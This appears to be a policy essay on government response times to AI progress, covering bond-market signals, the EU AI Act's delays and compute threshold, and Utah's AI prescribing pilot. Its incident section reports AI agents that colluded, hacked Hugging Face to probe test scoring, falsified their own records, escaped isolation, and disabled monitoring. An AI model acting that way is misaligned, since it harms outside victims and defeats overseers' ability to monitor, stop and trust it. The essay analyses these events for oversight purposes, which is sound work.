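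The same price movements have led to opposite conclusions. In September 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper and answered the question in the title with "No". That version interpreted the lower yields as a sign that investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The July 2026 version concludes that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because a market with no direct connection to AI moves when new models appear. This conclusion is more careful because it doesn't depend on knowing why yields fell.

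### Could anyone profit from knowing?

Bond prices reflect information only if the people who have it can gain by trading on it. An investor who is sure that transformative AI is coming could bet on rising interest rates by selling borrowed bonds now and buying them back later at a lower price. But the investor couldn't spend the profit if AI killed everyone, and wouldn't need it if AI made everyone immensely rich. The bet therefore pays off in time only if other investors come to expect transformative AI before it arrives. A wealthy person who expects it could also spend more and save less, but tens of millions of people would have to do the same to move interest rates across the world.

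Chow and colleagues had answered part of this objection in their original post. They wrote that the bet fails only if AI transforms the world too suddenly for bond prices to adjust, and that believing this requires expecting a very abrupt transition and having a poor opinion of financial markets. They also suggested borrowing cheaply now and spending the money at once, for example on AI safety research, a strategy that works even if prices never adjust.

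They also estimated the potential profit. If long-term rates rose by three percentage points, Treasury bonds would lose at least $1 trillion in value, and they thought professional investors were unlikely to ignore such a sum. They acknowledged the risk that rates could first move the other way and force an investor to exit at a loss.

Borrowing is a good answer for an individual, but it doesn't explain how a few well-informed people would move bond prices. The objection is therefore strong when low rates are used to rule out a sudden and total transformation. It is weaker for a transition that raises growth to 5% or 10% over several years, because investors would expect to be alive and still care about money. Governments also have the best chance of managing this kind of transition.

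Some readers of the post doubted that bond traders had thought about transformative AI. One wrote that if they hadn't, "the market price can't tell you anything". Others replied that traders had a large incentive to start. They debated the Covid-19 pandemic as a test case. US share prices began to crash on February 20, 2020, weeks after some commenters had started stocking up on supplies but about three weeks before most of the public took the virus seriously. This suggests that a government might learn something from markets before the public does, but later than it would from the people who follow a subject most closely.

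Large bond investors now think about AI. PIMCO, which manages bond funds, cites both the work on model releases and the argument about safer debt, and suggests that AI may be "bond-bullish over the medium term", meaning it could raise bond prices and lower yields. So inattention is no longer a good explanation for low rates. Yet in March 2026, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates.

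### Do lenders slow AI down?

Investors could also restrain AI by refusing to fund it. Companies that borrow to pay for data centers and chips depend on their lenders. If lenders lost confidence, these companies would have to build fewer data centers, and AI progress might slow without any new law. But lenders care about repayment, so they have a reason to stop a project that will lose money and much less reason to stop a profitable one that puts other people at risk. News of faster progress doesn't seem to make them more cautious either. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on the bonds of financially strong companies also fell around AI releases that signaled faster progress. Lower yields save borrowers only a little (0.1 percentage points on $100 billion of borrowing is $100 million a year), but they encourage more building.

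Limits on lending would probably also come at a bad time. Credit tends to be plentiful while investors are optimistic and disappears when they panic. A government that relied on lenders to set the pace of AI might get several years of rapid construction followed by a financial crisis, and it would then have to rescue banks or pension funds while tax revenue was falling. The models that companies had already trained would still exist.

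### Reading yields in a finance ministry

A very large rise in long-term real yields would be worth investigating at once, particularly if short-term yields stayed low. If investors expected 2% growth for ten years and 30% for the next ten, the values from the first example would imply a ten-year real rate of 3% and a twenty-year rate of about 16%. Officials could use the gap to estimate roughly when investors expected the change.

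Governments could not tell from bond prices alone whether to expect a boom or a catastrophe. When Chow and colleagues raised the probability that transformative AI would cause extinction from 0% to 100%, the 30-year real rate in their model rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Officials would need other sources to learn which outcome investors expected, and the right policies for the two outcomes are very different.

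A warning in the form of higher interest rates would also be expensive for the government. US federal debt is about as large as a year's GDP, so each percentage-point rise in rates would eventually add about 1% of GDP to annual interest costs, once the government had replaced its old bonds with new ones. If investors came to see a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years and rates rose by the predicted 6.5 points, the extra interest would eventually exceed the current deficit of roughly 6% of GDP. The government would have to pay some of this interest before AI produced any of the expected growth.

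Low or falling yields should not reassure a ministry, because they are consistent with ordinary growth, great uncertainty, and rapid growth whose gains go to a few people. Small changes in yields around an AI model release are no more useful for setting a budget, since economists have studied them for a year and still disagree about what they mean.

Chow and colleagues suggest markets in GDP-linked bonds, which would pay more when the economy grew faster. If a treasury sold these alongside ordinary bonds, the difference in price would reflect expected growth more directly than interest rates do. The difference would still include compensation for risk, and few people might trade the new bonds at first. Their prices also could not help predict extinction, because no investor would be alive to collect the payments.

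## The EU AI Act and its postponed rules

Even if a government could predict the date of a singularity-like transition from bond prices, it would still have to write rules and make companies follow them. The European Union's AI Act shows how long that can take. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI will not apply until December 2027 because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

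High-risk AI includes software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. The category also covers safety parts in products such as medical devices and lifts. Companies that provide these systems will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems. The Act also bans a few practices and sets separate duties for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

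### From proposal to effect

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as hiring (originally August 2026) | 79 |
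| August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The table understates the response time for high-risk AI, because the Commission was working on the problem before it made the proposal. For general-purpose models, the response time should be counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because the 2021 draft had no duties for them and legislators wrote most of these duties after the release. The duties took 32 months from that date to apply and 44 months to become enforceable. Even at the slowest of METR's rates, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow about 100-fold in 44 months.

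The slow process had one advantage. If the EU had passed the draft within 18 months, the Act would have contained nothing about the models that now matter most, and legislators would have had to reopen it almost at once. The delay illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators learned more about what to regulate while the companies grew.

### Why the high-risk rules need standards

The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, but mostly leaves the details of how to measure them to technical standards. The Commission asks the European standards organizations to write these standards, and experts from companies, national standards bodies and other groups negotiate the text. Once the Commission has published a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which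 means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove in another way that it complies.

This arrangement lets engineers update the details without a new vote in Parliament. It also means a law can be finished before companies know how to follow it. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which began the postponement, reported in November 2025 that the standards were still missing but did not explain why.

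Legislators left the details to experts partly to keep the law flexible, but this became one of the slowest steps. Part of the reason is probably that the experts work by consensus and began before legislators had settled the final text. Some of the subject matter was also new, since engineers had decades of tests to draw on for a standard on lift cables but no comparable experience of measuring whether hiring software respects fundamental rights.

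National governments were late too. They had until August 2025 to name a contact point for the authorities that will enforce the rules. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission they had done so, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. Finished standards alone would therefore not have made the rules work on time.

### Eight months to postpone a law

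The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, passed much faster than the Act had. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives the main dates. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on May 7, 2026. The Council adopted the final text on June 29, and it entered into force on July 27, six days before the August 2 deadline. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* had pointed out that if legislators missed that deadline, the original high-risk dates would apply, probably before the standards were ready.

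So the EU can change a law in 250 days when it faces a deadline. Postponing a rule is easier than writing one, but legislators also used the same bill to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Council proposed the ban in March 2026, and it has applied since December 2, less than nine months later. This was an unusually favorable case, because the harm was easy to understand and a suitable bill was already before Parliament. Even so, it suggests that the 79 months in the table are a poor guide to how fast the EU could act in an emergency.

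The delay for listed uses is 16 months. A delay of that length matters less for a rule about record-keeping in loan decisions than it would for a rule about the most capable models. A bank's duty to let a person oversee its software will probably still make sense in 2027.

Some systems may never have to comply with the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final amendment, lets a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the rules apply keep selling that type and model without complying, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to release exempt systems. Frequent updates may end many of these exemptions, depending on what regulators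 count as a significant change.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the new dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". Legislators therefore had a rough estimate of what companies would save but no comparable estimate of how much the delay might harm job applicants or borrowers.

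### How the dates became fixed

Under the Commission's first draft, the high-risk rules would apply to listed uses six months after the Commission decided that enough standards, guidelines or other aids were available, and to products twelve months after that decision. Without a decision, the rules would apply to listed uses on December 2, 2027 and to products on August 2, 2028.

The final law kept only those fallback dates. The dropped condition could have made the rules apply earlier than those dates, but not later. For example, if the Commission had declared the aids ready on March 2, 2027, the rules for listed uses would have applied on September 2, three months earlier than they now will. A decision after June 2, 2027 would not have changed their start date.

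Legislators gave up this chance of earlier protection mainly to make the dates predictable. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects comments from 21 member states, including Ireland, which preferred fixed extensions for legal certainty. The Council and the two responsible committees in Parliament also chose fixed dates. The final law still depends on the standards, but it puts the pressure on the Commission to have them ready in time.

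Businesses disagreed about how to set the dates for the postponed rules. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates. SME United, which represents smaller firms, wanted the dates to depend on standards and official guidance. Small firms may have little guidance on how to meet a vague requirement until somebody publishes a standard, whereas large companies can hire lawyers and engineers to interpret it.

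The condition was also badly designed. The Commission would have judged whether the aids were sufficient while also being responsible for producing some of them, and companies would have had as little as six months' notice. Companies that help write standards might also have had a reason to work slowly, at least until the fallback date. A trigger based on a published number that no interested party controls would avoid many of these problems. The EU's experience is evidence against triggers that depend on an official's judgment, but much weaker evidence against conditional law in general.

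It is also weak evidence of whether a law could keep up with AI, because the condition depended on whether the paperwork was ready. If AI had suddenly become far more capable in early 2027, nothing in the draft would have brought the rules forward.

Postponing a fixed deadline saves money for companies that waited to comply. Those that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to. If the standards are late again in 2027, more companies may bet on another postponement.

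### A line at 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. A training run of that size would take about 29 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of smaller general-purpose models mainly have to provide documentation and respect copyright.

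A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate the computation before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a definition of intelligence. But the same number of operations buys more capability every year. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a model that once needed 10^25 operations needs about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later:

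10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

| Years later | Operations needed if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Operations needed if it grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 |

After two years, a developer could therefore match the original model with a ninth of the computation and stay well below the threshold. To keep covering models with that capability, the Commission would have to divide the threshold by three every year.

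The Commission might instead want to catch only the most advanced models of the day, in which case the threshold would have to rise. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, it would need to be 16 times as high after two years. By then, a threshold that tracks a fixed level of danger and one that tracks the frontier would differ by a factor of 144. The Commission has to decide which of the two it wants to track before it can sensibly update the threshold.

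Computation used to run a model weakens the threshold further. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the legal limit, and the model solves a certain kind of programming problem in 5% of its attempts. If a computer can check the answers and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 99% of the time. The user uses 100 times as much computation as a single attempt would need, but the legal total stays the same because it counts only computation used to improve the model before release. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has a similar effect.

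Repeated attempts help much less when nobody can check the answers. Each attempt also costs money, which limits what people with small budgets can do, but that protection may be brief. If running costs fell tenfold each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, 100 attempts would cost as much in two years as one does now.

The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, taking into account its test results, its number of users and other criteria. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. This largely fixes the legal gap, but it depends on someone noticing the model first.

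### Rules designed to change quickly

Legislators expected the threshold to become outdated, so they allowed the Commission to change it by delegated act, a rule that the Commission writes under a power granted by Parliament and the Council. After the Commission adopts one, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect if neither objects, or sooner if both say they won't.

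If drafting took six months and the objection period three, a new threshold would take effect nine months after work began. If efficiency tripled each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 2.3 in that time. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 5.6. The Commission could allow for this by setting a threshold that would be right a year or two later. Delegated acts are therefore fast enough for the current rate of change, but perhaps not for a rate several times faster.

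The 2026 amendment kept this power, but the Commission had apparently not used it by early December 2026. Parliament or the Council can revoke it at any time. Legislators can delegate only the non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission could not use the power to create a whole new set of duties for self-improving AI.

Codes of practice are the Act's other fast instrument. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models in about nine months, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. It covers transparency, copyright and safety, and gives developers a detailed way to show they meet their legal duties. The Commission published it in July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline but three weeks before the duties applied. The high-risk standards missed their deadline by much longer.

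The code of practice was quick to produce, but it gives regulators less leverage. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can argue that it complies in some other way. The amendment notes that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU, which could have made a voluntary text more like a common rule.

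Still, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendment does not suspend or defer the duties for the most capable models. This is the best defense of the Act as a response to fast AI progress, because a singularity-like transition would probably begin with these models, not with software that sorts job applications. The parts of the law that waited for detailed standards were delayed by a year or more, while the part that combined broad duties with a quickly written code of practice stayed on schedule.

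### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year that the duties for general-purpose models applied, developers faced no penalty for ignoring them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

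The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU. He writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then, but that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

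By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Three weeks is a short response time for a regulator, but requesting information does not by itself make a model safer. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. Without such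 checks, a company could avoid those duties by reporting training computation below the threshold.

Checking such claims takes skilled staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office more systems to supervise. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.

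The maximum fine is large but amounts to only about 11 days of a company's revenue. A developer that expected to lose more than that by delaying a model might prefer to pay the fine. Restricting access to the market is a stronger threat, because it could cost the developer all its European sales. But it would also cut off European companies and public agencies from a model they may depend on, and the more they depend on it, the harder it will be for the Commission to carry out the threat.

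## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents and the official response

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking part in an OpenAI security test, and nobody had instructed them to attack another company. The United States had no federal law governing the most capable AI models at the time. The European Union had such rules but could enforce them only from August 2026.

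The company, the state of California and the federal government all responded, so their response times to the same event can be compared.

### What the agents were after

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure their hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

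Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scoring system to check how they had obtained those answers. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal an answer key. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were worried about.

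Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. That was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to help, though they describe these as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of their own records.

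OpenAI also decided what the researchers would examine, and it excluded its own investigation and its planned fixes. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but that concern about a harsh report discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. A government inspector with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

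### From the first warning to December

The table counts days from July 11, when the attack on Hugging Face began.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 5 | −6 | OpenAI starts treating trouble with an internal service as a security incident |
| July 11 | 0 | Agents begin attacking Hugging Face |
| July 21 | 10 | OpenAI announces the incident |
| August 18 | 38 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
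| August 26 | 46 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| September | 52 to 81 | White House accord |
| September 20 | 71 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 |
| October 4 | 85 | President Trump announces a federal AI task force |
| November 9 | 121 | OpenAI describes its new halt system |
| November 16 | 128 | California sues OpenAI |
| December 4 | 146 | Congress has still passed no law on frontier AI |

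The first failure was inside OpenAI. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's documents, reports that an internal software service became unstable and stopped on July 4. Security staff began responding the next day. Agents later used the same service to communicate and reach the internet, yet OpenAI launched the new test within three days of starting the security response.

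The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. So neither the company nor any government responded during the attack.

OpenAI's August pause was only partly a response to the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. The company decided on August 7 that Astra might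 qualify. The commitment resembled a trigger, but OpenAI wrote the condition, judged whether Astra met it and could rewrite the policy afterward.

The pause was also partial. It covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the newest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, while smaller training runs continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping.

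The first response in Washington was the September accord. Park, in the news site Forkast, describes the White House as pursuing voluntary cooperation on the same day that Republican attorneys general from more than a dozen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence for possible lawsuits. A voluntary accord, like the EU's code of practice, is quick to make but gives officials less leverage than a law.

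On October 4 the president announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. A task force can gather information and prepare decisions, but announcing one does not require developers to do anything. By the strict definition of response time, the federal response was therefore still incomplete in December.

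### A switch that works in 35 seconds

OpenAI's controls became much faster over the same months. In August the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

The next breach came on September 20, when an agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But according to 日本時事新聞, staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job, five times the 30 minutes that the August rule allowed for a serious alert. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, found the cause and added two independent barriers.

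The halt system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, is meant to shorten the last step. Each model running in OpenAI's research systems needs permission to keep producing output. Once staff decide to stop a job, Control Room withdraws the permission, and the output ends within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the system stores each permission briefly instead of checking it continuously, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate that delay. Researchers don't need to build a stop function into their programs. If Control Room fails, models lose permission and stop.

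The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do. In July the switch would have been useless for the first few days because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. On September 20 it would have shortened only the part of the two and a half hours that staff spent shutting the job down after deciding to do so.

OpenAI no longer waits for a human decision when its monitoring system detects that a model in research has reached the internet. The system now stops the work automatically while alerting the security team. If detection took 15 minutes, as it did in September, the whole response would take less than 16.

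Such differences matter because many agents work at once. If all 700 attackers had been active for two and a half days, they would have done 42,000 hours of work. Stopping them after two and a half hours would have limited the total to 1,750 hours, and stopping them after 35 seconds to about seven. No regulator working by letter or subpoena could act that fast, so the controls that stop an attack in progress have to be inside the company.

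The other controls OpenAI reported in November make a breach less likely. The company trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and has its strongest models continually try to break out. It monitors all output from those models during research and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

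### The company decides when to stop

OpenAI has reason to hesitate before using its switch, because stopping a large training run wastes expensive computing time and may let a competitor get ahead. In August the company estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computation as the work it checked. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its pauses hurt it competitively and wants all leading developers to accept the same limits.

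That request is evidence that voluntary restraint is under strain, even at a company that has practiced it. It also suits OpenAI, because shared rules would place the burden of caution on its rivals too. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing the riskiest kind of training run. No federal law yet requires this.

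An order to stop takes effect in 35 seconds, but a government that relies on the company's switch also depends on the company's monitoring to know when that order is needed. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

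OpenAI's system also covers only OpenAI, and by mid-August every major AI developer had reported recent security incidents. Anthropic's models, for example, had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests in which they were mistakenly given internet access.

Governments could still benefit from the switch without operating it themselves. A law could require every leading developer to have one, let outsiders test it without warning, and specify which events require the company to use it. Officials could then check the system in advance over days or weeks instead of having to intervene within minutes in an emergency. An agency could do this much more realistically, but it would need access to company systems, which METR had only by invitation.

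### Was the government too slow?

The New York Times reported on September 27, 2026, that government had been too slow. At that point, 78 days after the attack began, no federal law covered the most capable models, the task force had not been formed, and California had not filed its lawsuit.

The lack of a new law is weak evidence for this view by itself. Even in December, only 146 days had passed since the attack, and democratic legislatures rarely write, debate and pass a complex law that quickly. The EU needed about eight months to amend its AI Act, even though it had a fixed deadline and a text to work from.

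A better argument is that the United States had no such law in July, more than five years after the EU began work on one, so federal officials had to begin with voluntary arrangements. AI also kept improving during those 146 days, so by December a law designed around the July incident would already have applied to more capable agents.

Some officials also lacked basic facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. But the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Legislation that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered it.

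### What California did with old laws

The opposing view is that existing law worked. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI after 128 days without waiting for a new statute. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on September 6 that he had already opened an investigation, and quoted him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

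The lawsuit relies on two general laws. California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. Public nuisance law lets officials act against conditions that endanger the public, such as a polluted river, and Bonta argues that it also covers a company whose experiments can lead to attacks on other people's computers. He is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

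Laws this general have an advantage when technology changes quickly. The nuisance provision that Bonta cites dates from 1872 and doesn't mention any technology, so it cannot become outdated in the way that a limit of 10^25 operations can. But a company may not know what the provision requires until a court decides. OpenAI says it is being singled out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

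The state also had leverage from an earlier dispute. In 2025 Bonta had allowed OpenAI to restructure only after it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. The agreement gave his office a reason to watch the company closely, but it did not prevent the attack.

Some AI-specific law also existed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to comply with California's and the EU's laws on frontier AI. It covers released models but only some risks from models used internally. The title page of California's complaint cites only the two general laws. That supports the claim that old law was enough to start a case, but it doesn't show that special rules for AI are unnecessary.

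Starting a case also does not by itself change what a company does. By early December no court had ordered OpenAI to do anything, and Bonta's allegations remained unproven. Public nuisance cases can be very slow. Local governments in California sued paint makers over lead paint in 2000, and the companies settled in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but only if persuaded that the danger is urgent, and OpenAI can point to the safeguards it has added since July to argue that it is not.

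The size of any penalty is also uncertain. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

The threat of a lawsuit may have already changed OpenAI's behavior before California sued, since the company knew the state was investigating when it announced its pauses and its halt system, both before the suit. But OpenAI also had other reasons to act, including Astra's abilities and the damage to its reputation, so its conduct after July can't show how much the law contributed. Its conduct before July is more informative, because the same general laws were in force and the possibility of being sued did not lead OpenAI to isolate its agents properly.

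The investigation did produce some information. The Attorney General's Office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company had just made six more incidents public. The state complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and that it still lacks details of all the incidents. Legal powers can therefore get more information from a company than its own announcements provide, but a company that resists can slow the process.

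Both views are partly right. California opened a legal case quickly by the standards of complex litigation, while the federal government had produced nothing binding by December. Neither had yet forced OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

### If such incidents came every week

One large attack left officials several months to investigate. Weekly attacks would not. The number of cases open at any time is roughly the number of new ones per week multiplied by how many weeks each takes:

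| Response | Time taken in 2026 | Cases open at once with one incident a week |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause after the September breach | 11 days | 1.6 |
| METR's investigation, counted from the attack to its report | 46 days | 6.6 |
| California's lawsuit, counted from the attack to its filing | 128 days | 18 |

OpenAI's pauses would be the first to fail. If every incident led to an 11-day halt, the next incident would occur before the last halt ended, and training would never resume. The company would have to stop developing its most capable models or stop pausing after each incident. Competition would push it to stop pausing unless its rivals faced the same rule.

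The next shortage would be of skilled investigators. METR and Redwood needed three researchers and free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for a report with a narrow scope. At one incident a week, the same work would cost about $21 million a year in model use alone. It would also require around 20 skilled researchers at a time, if each team stayed on its case from the attack until it published its report. Governments could easily afford this, but they might not find enough researchers. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that shorter initial ones could establish the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

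Separate lawsuits would fall furthest behind, as 18 more incidents would occur before the state filed its first complaint. California's approach could cope better than a series of claims for damages, because a single court order on how OpenAI tests its models would also apply to later incidents. The order would have to set conditions that someone could check without a new trial each time.

Frequent incidents would let officials compare cases and see which safeguards worked, and public pressure might persuade Congress to act much faster than it did in 2026. But OpenAI found out about the July break-in because Hugging Face told it, and if incidents were frequent, more of the victims would probably be hospitals or local governments, which are less likely than an AI company to notice an attack and trace its source.

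Minor incidents may already be this frequent. If OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control all happened within a year, they averaged more than one a week.

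## Utah's AI prescribing pilot and permission in stages

California and the federal government acted on OpenAI's agents only after the attack. A regulatory sandbox involves the government earlier. A regulator suspends a rule for one company, for a limited time and on agreed conditions, and uses the results to decide whether to change the rule for everyone. In October 2026, Utah used its sandbox to let an AI from the startup Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne.

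Patients subscribe for $4.99, answer basic health questions and upload photos of their faces. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI analyzes the photos, recommends a treatment and checks in every week. Patients who don't improve go to one of Nolla's clinicians.

### A waiver for one company

Nobody may practice medicine in Utah without a license, and software can't get one. In 2024 the state legislature created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can negotiate exceptions. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can't change the rule itself, and the agency that enforces the rule must also sign each exception. Each exception covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions.

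Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, received Utah's first clinical exception. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice while the company follows the agreement. It makes a similar promise to doctors whose only involvement is having their names on the AI's renewals. Injured patients can still sue, and all other laws apply.

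Nolla's contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company from limiting its liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Its 12-month period starts when customers can use the product. Doctronic's period started when the contract was signed, more than two months before its launch in January 2026, so preparation took up part of the state's first test.

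Nolla's AI can prescribe only a short list of drugs that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. A "hard stop" prevents the AI from prescribing if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

### Supervision that loosens

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that doctors review Nolla's prescriptions in three stages. Utah had already used similar stages for Doctronic and for Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions.

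| Company | Doctor approves first | Doctor reviews afterward | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |
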